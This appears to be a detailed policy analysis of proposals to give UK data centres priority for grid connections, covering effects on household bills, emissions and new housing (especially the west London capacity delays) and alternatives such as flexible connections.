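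DESNZ described both effects in the annex to *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* and concluded that there was "too much uncertainty at this point" to say which would be larger. That was fair, because the policy had no published list of projects, but ministers therefore proposed priority without knowing whether it would raise or lower bills.

### Estimates of the effect on household bills

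Since then, several organisations and commentators have argued that data centres could reduce bills. Energy UK's *Response to Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres* (2026) suggested that data centres could make up for slower-than-expected growth in electric heating and transport, which would otherwise leave fewer users to share the cost of the grid. It also called future demand from data centres highly uncertain.

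Boswall makes a more detailed calculation in *Data Centres' Dilution Dividend*, a blog post that argues for faster building. He estimates that an average household would save £16 to £20 a year if data centre capacity grew from 1.6 GW to 6 GW by 2030, £10 to £12 if it reached 4 GW, and £5 to £7 if it reached 3 GW. Most of the saving would come from transmission charges, because the £11.75 billion that users must cover each year would be spread over 410 million MWh instead of 365 million.

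Those savings do not include the effect on the wholesale price of electricity. Extra demand keeps more expensive power stations, usually gas-fired ones, running for longer. Boswall puts the initial increase at £5 to £10 per MWh if the supply of electricity does not grow. That would cost his average household £17 to £34 a year, enough to cancel most or all of the saving. He expects the increase to fade within two to four years as new generation opens. He estimates that the cost could reach about £85 a year if the government failed to secure that generation.

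In *To Cut Electricity Bills, Britain Needs to Use More, Not Less*, the consultancy BCG estimates that adding 14 GW of data centres would take £35 off a household's annual electricity bill by 2035, from the £996 it otherwise expects. The saving depends on the data centres locating where the grid has room, using power flexibly, paying for the costs they cause and not requiring much new generation. The last condition would be hard to meet, because 14 GW running at 80% of capacity would use almost 100 million MWh a year, about a third of what Britain uses now.

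American experience shows that data centres can raise electricity prices when supply does not keep up with demand. In an article for the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics, Zhou and Zou cite an estimate that data centres have raised US wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average, and by up to 25% in the most exposed areas. Matikainen and Chanda (2026), in *Submission to the UK government consultation*, report price rises of up to 267% over five years near clusters of data centres, though this figure does not separate the effect of data centres from other causes. They also point out that large American companies can negotiate special rates, which may have pushed more of the cost onto households.

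Matikainen and Chanda also see a risk that other customers could end up paying for lines built for data centres that never open. Ofgem's proposed fee would recover some money from developers who drop out, and the Covenant asks data centres to pay their share of energy costs. The fee would not cover a data centre that connects but uses much less power than planned. BCG suggests requiring large users to commit to a minimum term, typically five to seven years, with a financial guarantee.

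These estimates compare a Britain with more data centres to one with fewer, so they don't measure the effect of priority, which may only change which project uses a substation first. If a data centre takes capacity that a factory would have used in the same year, the factory's network charges are lost and households could save almost nothing. Priority is more likely to lower bills where capacity would otherwise go unused, or where an investor would otherwise go abroad and nobody else could use the connection.

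### Electricity discounts in AI Growth Zones

The government has promised cheaper electricity to data centres in some AI Growth Zones from April 2027, with a review in 2030. The maximum discounts are £24 per MWh in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in North East England. The government estimates that a 500 MW data centre could save up to £80 million a year. Only two of the five zones, Lanarkshire and North East England, are in the areas eligible for these discounts.

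The discount exists because wind farms in Scotland and northern England sometimes produce more power than the lines to the south can carry. NESO then pays wind farms to reduce their output and pays generators elsewhere to replace it. BCG puts the cost of these "constraints" at £1.7 billion in 2024/25, which consumers pay through their bills. A data centre near the wind farms can use some of the surplus and so reduce the cost.

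The government plans to return that saving to the data centre by exempting it from part of the charges for running the electricity system. It says other billpayers will face "no additional cost". CMS says the discount is meant to match the saving, up to the maximum for each area. Addleshaw Goddard's *Scotland’s first AI growth zone* adds that the government will decide the method after a consultation.

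If the method is accurate, other consumers will not pay more, but they will benefit only when the saving exceeds the discount. If the method overstates the saving, other consumers will have to cover the charges that the data centre avoids. Boswall assigns a value of £90 to each MWh of wind power that NESO does not have to curtail. At that value, the full Scottish discount would pay for itself if at least 27% of the data centre's electricity came from wind power that would otherwise have gone unused. The threshold would be 16% in the North East.

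Boswall assumes 60% to 70% for a site in Scotland. That looks high, because a data centre runs around the clock while constraints occur mostly when it is windy. However, a much lower figure could still justify the discount. New transmission lines should reduce constraints over time, so a discount that pays for itself in 2027 may not do so in the 2030s. The 2030 review could correct this if the government is willing to reduce the discount for data centres that have already opened.

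### Carbon emissions

DSIT first estimated that AI computing would emit no more than 0.142 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. Carbon Brief's *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* found that this implied less than 2 grams per kilowatt-hour of electricity, although the government's 2030 target for the grid is 50 grams. In a correction, DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026) raised the estimate to between 34 million and 123 million tonnes over ten years, or 0.9% to 3.4% of the UK's projected emissions.

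Matikainen and Chanda's central estimate is that data centres' emissions will be about 12 million tonnes a year by 2035, close to the top of DSIT's range. They assume that data centres will generate about 30% of their power on site, half of it from gas. DSIT expects emissions near the bottom of its range if the government meets its clean power target.

Faster grid connections could reduce emissions from data centres that would otherwise burn gas while they wait. But giving data centres priority could increase emissions if it delayed a project switching from fossil fuels to electricity, as the port in DESNZ's example hopes to do.

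## How new homes get electricity, and what happened in west London

In 2022, competition with data centres for grid capacity began to delay new housing in three west London boroughs, Hillingdon, Ealing and Hounslow.

### From application to supply

In the affected parts of west London, the distribution network operator is Scottish and Southern Electricity Networks (SSEN). A housebuilder can start with a budget quote or a feasibility study, or go straight to a formal application, according to the Greater London Authority's *Suggestions for developers pursuing projects in areas of West London* (2025). The process then runs roughly as follows:

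1. The company checks whether the local substation and the cables feeding it can carry the extra load.
2. If the scheme is above a certain size, the company also asks NESO whether the transmission network can supply more power to the area.
3. The company sends a quote with a price and a connection date. It designs the cheapest connection unless the developer asks for the fastest.
4. The developer accepts the quote and joins the queue.
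5. Once any reinforcement is complete, the company connects the site.

The Greater London Authority (GLA) report *West London Electrical Capacity Constraints* (2022) warned that a quote does not reserve any capacity until the developer pays to accept it. Housebuilders often wait for planning permission before they seek a connection offer. Data centre developers tend to secure their power years before the council hears about the project, the GLA told a London Assembly inquiry (2025). "First come, first served" therefore favoured data centres, even over housing schemes that were ready to build sooner.

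Network companies measure capacity in megavolt-amperes (MVA). For housing, 1 MVA is close to 1 MW. Until August 2022, SSEN needed clearance from the transmission side for any connection in west London above 0.25 MW. The threshold then rose to 1 MW.

New homes may have to wait for transmission capacity because all their power arrives through a grid supply point. Suppose one can deliver 200 MW, existing customers need 150 MW at the busiest time, and a data centre has contracted for the other 50 MW. A housing scheme that needs 2 MW must then wait for reinforcement, even if nobody has started building the data centre. The same can happen if the data centre connects directly to the transmission network, because it may use the same high-voltage lines as the homes.

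Under charging rules that Ofgem introduced in April 2023, a housebuilder normally pays for the cables and equipment that serve only its own site. Electricity customers in general pay for reinforcing the shared network, unless the work is exceptionally expensive. For most housing schemes, the main problem with reinforcement is therefore how long it takes.

### Is one data centre equivalent to 100,000 homes?

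SSEN assumed a demand of about 7 kilowatts (kW) per home when it estimated how many homes its west London measures had helped, according to the Greater London Authority's *West London Electricity Capacity Constraints* (2023). At that rate, the old threshold of 0.25 MW covered about 35 homes and the new one covers about 140.

SSEN did not give separate figures for homes with and without heat pumps. A heat pump raises a home's peak demand because it works hardest in cold weather, when households already use a lot of power. In *The UK tech energy grab* (Kobie, 2026), Anna Clarke of The Housing Forum, a housing industry body, said that developers who could not get enough capacity were going back to gas boilers.

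The London Assembly's planning committee compared the energy use of a typical AI data centre with that of 100,000 homes, in a passage quoted in Briefly's *'Power hungry' data centres making London housing crisis worse by delaying new homes*. Energy use is different from the grid capacity needed, because a data centre draws power steadily, while a home uses little for most of the day but much more at its peak. The table is based on a home using 2.5 MWh a year and a data centre running at 80% of its capacity on average.

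| Size of data centre | Homes using the same energy in a year | Homes needing the same capacity, at 7 kW each |
|---|---|---|
| 36 MW | 100,000 | 5,100 |
| 100 MW | 280,000 | 14,300 |
| 500 MW | 1.4 million | 71,400 |

The committee's comparison is modest as a statement about energy, because many planned AI data centres are much larger than 36 MW. But refusing one 36 MW data centre would free enough grid capacity for only about 5,000 homes at SSEN's planning figure, not 100,000. The number would be higher at a grid supply point serving a whole district, because households do not all reach their peak at the same moment. Even at 2 kW per home, 36 MW would supply only 18,000 homes.

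### West London in 2022

Affordable housing developers alerted the GLA in April 2022, after SSEN quoted them connection dates in the 2030s. In July the GLA warned that new applicants needing more than about 1 MW would have to wait several years, in some cases until 2035. Developments of fewer than 25 homes could still go ahead, subject to checks.

The press then reported a ban on new housing. The GLA and the three councils clarified in August that the long waits might delay some homes but that councils would still consider every planning application. Data Center Dynamics' *GLA wants to change applications process to ease West London power crisis* reported that builders and data centre companies denied there was any problem. Their denial is hard to reconcile with the connection dates SSEN was quoting.

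By June 2023, National Grid, which owns the transmission network there, had pushed back the completion date for its upgrades at every grid supply point in the area to 2037. It blamed the growing number of applications, which required more new lines and equipment. Work on that scale typically needs national planning consent, which takes eight to ten years.

The table shows how far the dates moved. It also shows when SSEN expected the first new capacity on its own network, according to the Greater London Authority's *West London Electricity Capacity Constraints Update* (2025).

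| Grid supply point | Transmission upgrade, earlier date | Transmission upgrade, since June 2023 | First new distribution capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ealing | 2025 | 2037 | 2026 |
| Willesden | 2026 | 2037 | None planned |
| Laleham | 2031 | 2037 | None planned |
| North Hyde | 2033 | 2037 | 2027 |
| Iver | 2035 | 2037 | 2027 |

A developer near Ealing who had expected to wait three years in 2022 now faced a wait of 14.

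### What had filled the grid

Data centre developers had contracted for more than 3 GW in the region by November 2022, according to the system operator's statement in the Greater London Authority's *West London Electricity Capacity Constraints*. They wanted sites near the fibre-optic cables that run along the M4 motorway towards the Atlantic.

It is less clear how much of that power the data centres were using. At a workshop in December 2022, the GLA asked data centre companies whether they had spare capacity that nearby homes could borrow, and whether they applied for more than they needed. Six months later it had received only a "limited response". SSEN had begun comparing how much power recently connected customers used with the capacity they had contracted for, but did not expect to find much to spare.

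The Energy Networks Association, which represents the network companies, blamed batteries as well as data centres, according to E&T's *West London homebuilding on pause as electricity grid hits capacity*. National Grid said batteries were only a small part of the problem, since it had just two battery projects under contract in the region. National Grid's account is more convincing for the transmission network because it is based on contracts.

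Some of the shortage was physical. According to SSEN, peak demand in 2021/22 had already exceeded the rated capacity of four out of nine local substations in and around Ealing. The busiest, at Southfield Road, reached 118% of its rated capacity. Cancelling a data centre's unused contract would not in itself have relieved those substations. The GLA in 2023 described the transmission network, by contrast, as full "contractually" but not "physically".

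### How the network companies found room for homes

The first remedy was the higher threshold, which from August 2022 let SSEN connect schemes of up to 1 MW without waiting for the transmission upgrades, provided its own network had room.

The next step was to phase connections, which the companies call "ramping". SSEN had assumed that a development would need its full supply on the first day, although builders usually finish large estates over several years. From April 2023 a scheme could add up to 1 MW a year, to a maximum of 10 MW. In the GLA's example, a 5 MW scheme near Willesden could start at once and have its full supply by 2027/28. Without phasing, it would have to wait until 2037.

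SSEN reviewed the offers it had made to housing developers over the previous 18 months to see which ones the new approach would help.

| Size of scheme | Could now connect | Still held up by the local network | Still held up by the transmission network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25–1 MW | 27 | 8 | 0 |
| 1–10 MW, phased | 15 | 14 | 0 |
| Over 10 MW | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 42 | 22 | 2 |

The new approach removed the transmission delay for all but two of the 66 schemes, although those two made up almost a third of the capacity. A third of the schemes still had to wait for SSEN's own network. Progress was slow at first. By June 2023, developers had accepted offers under the higher threshold for 20 projects with about 1,350 homes, and no one had completed an agreement for a phased connection.

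In March 2024 the companies began to allow increases of more than 1 MW a year, as the Greater London Authority's *West London Electricity Capacity Constraints* (2024) explains. SSEN planned to make room on its local network by paying customers to use less electricity at busy times. It sought 81 MW of reductions in May 2024 and a further 160 MW in August, but both rounds fell short because the area had too few suitable customers.

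A study of capacity that customers had secured but were not using worked better. Some customers had cancelled their projects, while others had overestimated how full their sites would be or had not made planned investments. SSEN shared out the capacity according to queue position, timing and need. It could then offer capacity or an earlier date to all 34 developers the GLA had identified, which allowed 3,315 homes to go ahead.

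The GLA's running totals count homes for which developers had secured a connection. They do not show how many were finished or occupied.

| Date | Homes helped by the GLA | All homes known to the GLA |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7,823 | 12,579 |
| February 2025 | 11,690 | 16,944 |
| September 2025 | 12,674 | 21,643 |

The often-quoted 12,000 homes are those in the middle column. By February 2025, the GLA knew of only one scheme that had planning permission, was ready to proceed and still lacked a connection. But connection offers are confidential, so the GLA depended on developers to come forward. Its totals would leave out any builder who gave up without telling anyone, and they do not show how long each home was delayed.

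In March 2024 SSEN found a way to connect 88 MW of projects known to the GLA, including some that were not housing. That was about 3% of the capacity data centres had contracted for in the region, and less than a single 100 MW data centre would need.

The rescue shows that network companies can find some usable capacity without building new lines, even when the queue is full. SSEN did not say which customers held the unused capacity, so the rescue does not show that data centres were hoarding power. The companies also cannot repeat the exercise indefinitely. The GLA warned in 2023 that the higher threshold and phased connections were not a long-term solution, because the network was becoming physically full too.

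### The London Assembly's "Gridlocked" report

The London Assembly, which scrutinises the mayor, published its planning committee's findings on 1 December 2025 as *Gridlocked: how planning can ease London's electricity constraints*. The headline of the Assembly's press release, *Data Centres delay housing delivery* (2025), overstates the findings. The committee called growing demand for electricity, including from data centres, a key factor "contributing to" delays.

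It also warned that data centres' demand could grow by 200% to 600%. In *New homes delayed by 'energy-hungry' data centres*, Cress says they currently account for less than 10% of UK demand. This looks like a mistake, since the passage Briefly quotes puts their demand at under 10 terawatt-hours out of 319, or about 3%.

Witnesses disagreed about the cause of the shortage. The Colne Valley Regional Park, a conservation body that objects to data centres on local Green Belt land, complained that a 50% expansion of the Iver substation would serve only data centres when it could have served homes. But data centre developers had paid large sums in advance for their connections, and National Grid had used their demand to justify the expansion, which might not have happened without them. techUK blamed rules that stopped network companies from building until a developer had applied. The GLA also wanted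 more investment ahead of demand.

The GLA told the committee that it had seen no comparable effect on housing elsewhere in London, although data centres faced delays throughout the city. It also said developers were running cables across several boroughs to reach a substation with spare capacity. These cables disrupt traffic and can use up capacity in places where nobody expected a data centre.

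The committee made ten recommendations, which UK Property Forums' *GLA highlights the West London infrastructure squeeze* lists. The most relevant to housing were:

- a separate planning category for data centres, which the government would have to create;
- a data centre policy in the next London Plan, the mayor's planning strategy, with an assessment of energy demand for each large user;
- prompt publication of the GLA's forecast of data centre growth;
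- seats for the GLA and London Councils, which represents the boroughs, on NESO's regional energy planning board for London.

New Power's *GLA calls for more council involvement in NESO's regional plans* (2025) led with the last of these. The mayor has since accepted the idea of a data centre policy. According to the London Assembly's *Data centres under spotlight*, the draft London Plan would require boroughs to choose data centre locations based partly on electricity capacity and the effect on housing.

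These measures could steer future data centres away from crowded parts of the grid. They would have less effect on existing contracts, because a council cannot reassign grid capacity that a developer has already secured. London depends on Ofgem, NESO and the network companies to do that.

It also depends on the new lines. Andrew Dakers of the business group West London Business told Cress that National Grid was trying to bring another 7 GW into the area by 2037, and that this was too late. His organisation told the committee that much of the new capacity would not be available until 2036 or later.

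### Why a priority list could work differently

In west London, data centre contracts delayed new homes under the "first come, first served" system. This doesn't show how a priority list would affect homes, because nobody had priority in 2022. The data centres were ahead because they had applied earlier, and most of them might not have qualified for a short list of nationally important projects.

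A priority list could make it harder to connect new homes if a favoured data centre took capacity that a distribution company would otherwise have used for them. It could also make little difference if network companies kept letting small and phased schemes connect without waiting for transmission upgrades. That exception helped west London's homes more than any change in the order of the queue, and it worked because each scheme added so little to demand.

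## Would priority for data centres delay new homes?

### The builders' warning

Stallard's BBC report *Prioritising AI data centres could block new homes, builders warn*, published the day the consultation opened, quoted Steve Turner, executive director of the Home Builders Federation. Turner objected that the government had left housing out of the projects it named as possible priorities. He said that unless ministers also prioritised homes, the result would be an "effective moratorium on new homes in areas where capacity is constrained". He also complained that regulation, planning and policy together favour energy-hungry data centres over energy-efficient family homes.

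The federation does not appear to have published a response to the consultation, so these remarks are the best record of its case. It argues that a full grid already stops housebuilding in some places, and that a priority list without homes on it would prolong the problem. The delays in west London partly support the first claim. Stallard wrote that, according to London Assembly members, a moratorium was "already the reality" in parts of the capital, but the Assembly's committee had described temporary delays to some developments. The second claim is a prediction that the west London case can't test.

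Turner's complaint about planning is harder to assess. Data centre developers still need planning permission, and many still apply to the local council for it. Stallard's report that local objections cannot block data centres because the government has classed them as critical national infrastructure is therefore too strong.

Other organisations shared the builders' concern. Rico Wojtulewicz of the National Federation of Builders told Kobie that as more homes switch from gas to electricity, "in some locations, the choice will be housing or data centre". Donald Campbell of Foxglove, a legal campaign group, argued that data centres conflict with the government's aims on housing and net zero. The law firm Stephenson Harwood expected any industry that ministers leave off the list to have similar worries. A few respondents to Ofgem's call for input warned against fast-tracking data centres at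 the expense of other strategic demand. Ofgem recorded industry, hydrogen, vehicle charging and carbon capture as examples of that demand, but not housing.

Kobie wrote in March that the policy put the government's target of 1.5 million new homes at risk. Ministers set that target in 2024 for a parliament that must end by 2029. A listed data centre could make the target harder to reach if it took capacity that homes could have used in 2028, but reserving capacity for 2034 would affect only homes built after the deadline.

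Grid connections may not be builders' main worry nationally. *HBF's Autumn Budget submission 2026* (2026), from the Home Builders Federation, has six headings, on first-time buyers, the cost of regulation, taxes, affordable housing, planning departments and skills, and none is about electricity. A shortage of grid capacity could still be the main obstacle in a few districts, and Turner claimed only that.

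### How homes could lose capacity

The clearest risk to new homes is that the draft rules allow grid capacity to be reallocated. In its March analysis, DESNZ told developers that released capacity would go to "an important project", which might not be the next in the queue. Homes would lose out if the next in the queue was a distribution company that needed more power for an area with new housing. Yet DESNZ entered "N/A" for the costs to society in its table of affected groups.

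The draft rules also allow capacity to be reserved in places where new homes are waiting for a connection. The Secretary of State would not have to check which other projects needed the same capacity. A 500 MW data centre would probably have its own substation, but it could share high-voltage lines with the grid supply point that serves the surrounding towns. Reserving capacity on those lines could delay the distribution company's request for more power, even before anyone had bought the data centre site.

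It is less clear whether homes could drop down the order within a batch of applications. NESO would not rank a housing estate directly against a data centre, because its methodologies exclude demand on the distribution networks. However, distribution companies sometimes have to ask NESO for more capacity on behalf of their customers. Ofgem noted in June that NESO's reordering of the transmission queue may also affect larger distribution projects that have an impact on the transmission network. Neither NESO nor Ofgem explained whether a request for new homes would compete in the same batch as a listed data centre. If it did, those homes could be delayed like the third-placed project in DESNZ's steel example, which would lose five years. This is conjecture, and NESO could settle the question with brief guidance.

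DESNZ has published no draft rules for extending priority to the distribution networks, so any estimate of their effect on homes is also a guess. Part of the effect could come before the rules, because distribution companies' existing duty to have regard to designated plans would apply to the list from the day it took effect.

DESNZ also repeated an earlier promise to designate the Industrial Strategy, so that network companies could prioritise projects that create high-quality jobs and the most economic value. Suppose a distribution company has 5 MW of capacity left and must choose between a housing estate and a factory in one of the strategy's eight sectors. Only the factory could cite a designated plan in its favour, unless ministers also designated one that covered housing.

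In October's Data Centre Covenant, the government offered to help transfer data centres' pre-2030 connection contracts to strategically important data centres, according to Bot Mutiny. Capacity transferred directly between data centres does not become available to others in the queue, including any new homes. The offer may not change much, because developers can already sell a project along with its connection and the government has not explained how its help would work.

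### Why the effect could be small

Most housing sites need little power. An estate of 100 homes needs about 0.7 MW, which is within the 1 MW exemption from transmission delays in west London. If other network companies have similar exemptions, a priority list for the transmission network would hardly affect the average site. The risk of delay is greater for new towns and large estates.

The first phase of priority would also not change the distribution queue, so a data centre on the list could not overtake a housing estate in the local network company's queue, where nearly all housebuilders wait. New homes could still be delayed if their grid supply point depends on the same transmission capacity as a listed project.

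Whether new homes are delayed may depend even more on location. AI Growth Zones are the only projects that DESNZ firmly promised to list, and four of the five are in Wales, Scotland and North East England. Kobie describes the zones in Lanarkshire and South Wales as partly an attempt to use places with spare grid capacity and no housing pressure. The fifth zone, at Culham in Oxfordshire, is in a region where homes are scarce.

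The list could also include data centres outside the zones. More than 80% of the UK's data centres are in London and the South East, according to Kobie, and so is much of the housing shortage. Some of Ofgem's respondents doubted that developers would move away from these areas quickly and warned that badly designed incentives could concentrate even more data centres there. The builders would have much more reason to worry if ministers listed several sites around London than if they listed only the present zones.

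The government's best reply is that its reforms as a whole should help housing. DESNZ named housing first among the projects that speculation could delay, so it agrees with the builders about part of the problem. Ofgem presented its proposed fee as a way to free up grid capacity, and its definition of a viable project does not exclude homes.

There is probably a lot of capacity to free. Koopman (2026), in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*, cites a Science Works analysis that found only 13% of Britain's planned data centre capacity was under construction and more than two-fifths had no announced tenant. Ofgem acknowledged that many data centres sign their main customer late, so a missing tenant doesn't prove that a project is speculative. But housing would need only a small part of the capacity such projects might release. 1 GW would supply about 143,000 homes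 at 7 kW each.

That capacity would have to be in the right places, and it would not help where the local substation is physically overloaded, as in Ealing. Listed projects would also have first claim on any capacity they could use, so housing would benefit mainly where no listed project wanted it.

Ministers could put large housing sites on the list as well. Energy UK asked for a transparent way of comparing their social and economic benefits with those of other projects. Being on the list would help a new town, but many housing sites are too small to be included.

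Giving listed projects priority could substantially delay a big housing scheme that needs the same few megawatts. It would make no difference at a substation that no listed project needs, where homes must already wait under the present rules if the substation is full. "Moratorium" is therefore too strong a word for the likely effect across the country.

### One substation under four sets of rules

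Adam Bell of the consultancy Stonehaven told Kobie that the number of transformers at a substation limits how many circuits it can connect. A hypothetical example shows how the fee and the priority list would interact under this limit.

Suppose that a grid supply point has 60 MW to spare from 2029 and will get no more until an upgrade in 2037, which will provide enough for everyone. Three projects want the 60 MW, in this order:

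1. A speculative data centre has an agreement to connect 60 MW in 2029, but its developer has no customer and no intention of building.
2. The distribution company has asked for 10 MW for an estate of about 1,400 homes.
3. A viable data centre wants 60 MW and could start with less. Ministers would put it on the list if they had one.

The example assumes that the fee persuades the speculative developer to leave, which Ofgem expects but has not shown. It also assumes that the network companies make no exceptions for housing.

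| Rules | Speculative data centre | Homes | Viable data centre | Capacity in use before 2037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's rules | Keeps its place but is never built | 2037 | 2037 | None |
| Fee alone | Leaves | 2029 | 50 MW in 2029, 10 MW in 2037 | 60 MW |
| Priority alone | Keeps its place but is never built | 2037 | 2037 | None |
| Fee and priority | Leaves | 2037 | 60 MW in 2029 | 60 MW |

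Priority alone achieves nothing here because the speculative developer gives up no capacity. The fee brings all 60 MW into use. Adding priority to the fee doesn't increase that total but moves 10 MW from the homes to the data centre. The 1,400 homes then wait eight years so that the data centre can start with its full supply instead of five-sixths of it.

Both sides can cite these results. The full package doesn't delay the homes compared with today's rules, under which they would wait until 2037 anyway, but it delays them by eight years compared with the fee alone. The second comparison is the better test of priority, since Ofgem could introduce the fee without giving data centres priority.

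Small changes to the example can alter the result:

- **A smaller data centre:** If the viable data centre needed only 50 MW, it and the homes could both connect in 2029 once the speculative developer had left. Priority would then harm nobody.
- **An exit without the fee:** The speculative developer might leave anyway, for instance after the council refused planning permission. Under today's rules the homes would then connect in 2029. With priority they would wait until 2037, so a priority list could leave them worse off than they are now.
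- **An investor who won't wait:** The viable data centre might need all 60 MW in 2029 or go abroad. Koopman reports that Microsoft withdrew from a planned AI data centre in Essex after delays in securing power threatened the timetable. Priority might then save the whole investment, and ministers would have a real choice between the data centre and the homes.

If the network companies made an exception for housing and allowed a phased connection of 1 MW a year from 2029, as they did in west London, the estate could have 8 MW by 2036 under today's rules. That would be enough for about 1,140 of its 1,400 homes. The substation could supply them safely because the speculative data centre would be using none of the capacity reserved for it.

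Once a working data centre was drawing 60 MW, the substation would be physically full, and connecting the same homes could overload it. The reforms are meant to replace idle contracts with real users, so they could weaken the arrangement that helped homes most in west London. The fee alone could have the same effect on later housing schemes, after the first 1,400 homes had connected. A data centre that increased its demand slowly would leave some capacity unused in its early years, but the network company would need to know how much and for how long.

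### What the government has offered since March

A limited search in early December found no direct government reply to the builders and no new protection for housing in the connections process. Energy UK had asked ministers to set out where AI policy would override other policies, such as housebuilding, so that companies would know where to invest. Ministers do not appear to have done so.

The Data Centre Covenant could bring waste heat and local investment to people who live near data centres, but money for a park or a town centre would not help a builder who cannot get a grid connection. None of HM Treasury's five tests, as Bot Mutiny summarises them, covers whether a data centre would delay new housing.

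Bot Mutiny reports that the AI minister will chair the Covenant's "Ministerial Control Centre", supported by a Treasury minister and ministers from DESNZ. It mentions no housing minister. Adding one would be a simple way to make sure somebody asked about homes before the government reserved or reallocated capacity.

Other announcements could help housing indirectly. When the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) launched Great British Grid in September, it promised faster connections for "families and businesses". More investment in the network should eventually help both, but the new body's long-term budget depends on a future spending review. The announcement also contained no measure for new homes. DESNZ's *The UK’s clean electrification roadmap* (2026), published in November, repeats the aim of connecting projects that are "ready and needed" first, but this gives homes no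 advantage over data centres while the rules treat every kind of demand as needed.

Housebuilders may have to press for anything more specific. CMS's *Grid Crunch* (2026) advised them in March that taking part in the consultation could be critical to avoiding a systematic disadvantage. They will have another chance to take part if DESNZ consults on the distribution network rules, which matter more to them than the transmission rules published so far.

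### What data would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be the list, with each project's size, connection date and grid supply point. Network companies could then publish how much capacity existing customers use at each point, how much other projects have under contract, and how many homes are waiting. Some of Ofgem's respondents asked for queue data and forecasts of spare capacity at this level of detail, mainly to discourage speculative applications. These figures would also show how often listed projects and large housing schemes compete for capacity, and if they rarely do, the builders' fear is mostly unfounded.

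Evidence on existing delays is poor outside west London. Kobie cites a 2024 survey by the property consultancy Knight Frank in which a third of residential developers reported delays because of grid constraints. That suggests a widespread problem, but doesn't show how many homes were affected, how long they waited, or whether data centres were responsible. SSEN's review of 66 housing offers in west London is a better model because it separated schemes delayed by the local network from those delayed by the transmission network. Other distribution companies could do the same, and repeat the review a year after priority begins.

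The most direct test would be for NESO to publish, each time it gave released capacity to a listed project, which project would otherwise have received it and how much longer that project would now wait. Where the capacity would have gone to a distribution company, the company could add how many homes were affected. Adding up those delays would show how much priority had delayed housing, separately from the effects of the fee and the general shortage of grid capacity.

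## Other ways to share out scarce grid capacity

The March consultation and the debate around it raised several alternatives to a priority list. Data centres could bid for capacity, build their own links to the grid, generate electricity while they wait for a connection, or accept limits on when they draw power. Some neighbouring countries also rank users differently.

### Flexible connections

A customer with a firm connection can draw its full contracted power at any time, so the network company has to plan for the busiest moment. A customer who accepts limits may be able to connect sooner. In *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand*, DESNZ names three types of flexible connection that its Connections Accelerator Service already helps projects to explore:

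- **Non-firm:** the network company can reduce the customer's supply when the grid is short of capacity. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, notes that the cut can be as much as 100% and that the customer typically gets no payment for it.
- **Ramped:** the supply grows in stages over several years, like the phased connections for homes in west London.
- **Profiled:** the maximum varies by time, for instance with a lower limit on winter evenings.

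Ofgem is also studying an "N-1 connection", which would depart from the security standard that normally requires the network to keep supplying large groups of customers after losing one major piece of equipment. Suppose a substation has two 300 MW transformers and its customers need 280 MW at the busiest time. Planners can count on only one transformer, so they have 20 MW to offer, although 320 MW is idle when both are working. A data centre that agreed to cut its demand almost instantly if a transformer failed could use much of this idle capacity. The 20 MW would remain available for about 2,900 homes, at 7 kW each.

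Ramping suits data centres because they usually fill up over several years. To make network planning less uncertain, Ofgem is considering making data centres disclose how fast they plan to grow and how much of their capacity they expect to use.

Developers told Ofgem that they often can't discuss these options with the network company before applying, so they may ask for the wrong type of connection. Network companies replied that bespoke arrangements take time and could look discriminatory. Ofgem thinks the current rules already let network companies adapt their offers.

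Energy UK sees a longer-term risk that network companies will rely on flexible connections and put off building new lines. It wants limits on how many such connections an area can have and how long they can last. Without those limits, households could benefit at first but later face delays to the grid upgrades they need.

### Making flexibility compulsory

DESNZ is considering whether to require very large users to provide a minimum amount of flexibility as a condition of connecting. NESO could then limit their demand when the system was under stress, within bounds set in advance. Other projects could volunteer to provide flexibility in return for an earlier or cheaper connection.

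In support of a compulsory backstop, Ofgem argues that planners have to make cautious assumptions when they are unsure how much power data centres will use. If NESO knew it could reduce their demand in an emergency, it could safely connect more data centres. Ofgem would prefer to rely mainly on voluntary measures, and said that wider use of them would reduce the need for compulsion.

Data centre operators object that they sell reliability. Many contracts promise "five nines", or 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Energy UK reports that payments for flexibility are often unclear or too small to justify the risk of breaking such a contract. Lenders may also be wary, because Ofgem expects studies of the backstop to produce a range for how often cuts might happen, not a fixed number and length.

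The objection is stronger for some data centres than for others. Developers told Ofgem that a site training AI models may be able to pause work more easily than one running cloud services for customers. Operators that own their computers can also delay tasks or move them to another site, while a landlord may have no control over its tenants' machines.

Energy UK supports a compulsory minimum for data centres and argues that they could meet it without interrupting computing. An operator could install more battery storage than it needs for emergencies and use the surplus when the grid is short. The extra storage costs money, but Energy UK says data centres could open several years before their full connection is ready. It also proposes moving projects that accept these terms through the queue faster, which would reward them for helping the grid instead of for their political importance.

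### Trials of flexible data centres

The main British trial took place at a London data centre run by Nebius, an AI cloud company. National Grid reports that over five days in December 2025 the partners sent the site more than 200 simulated requests to change its power use. Software from Emerald AI, an American company, met every request by slowing or rescheduling less urgent work on 96 of Nvidia's AI chips, while critical work continued as normal. Some tests imitated the surge in household demand at half-time in football matches.

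*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) describes an earlier trial in Phoenix, Arizona, as the first real-world demonstration of the Emerald software. The table's Phoenix figures come from *AI data centres can act as grid shock absorbers, UK trial shows* (2026), and the details of the London cuts come from Particle.news's *UK Trial Shows AI Data Centers Can Cut Power on Demand*.

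| | London | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| Largest reported cut | 40% | 25% |
| Speed | 30% in 30 seconds | 25% over 15 minutes |
| Longest reported cut | 10% for up to 10 hours | 25% for three hours |

The results are promising, but the equipment was tiny compared with the projects in the queue. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), a paper from Emerald AI, National Grid, Nvidia and others, reports similar tests on a 130 kW cluster, which was probably the London one. A 100 MW data centre is almost 800 times larger. Cutting the cluster's power by 40% saves 52 kW, about the capacity SSEN would allow for seven homes.

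The partners also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips, and National Grid says that Emerald AI is in its investment arm's portfolio. An independent test at a full-sized site would be more convincing. Particle.news reports that the London findings will guide a planned 100 MW facility in Virginia.

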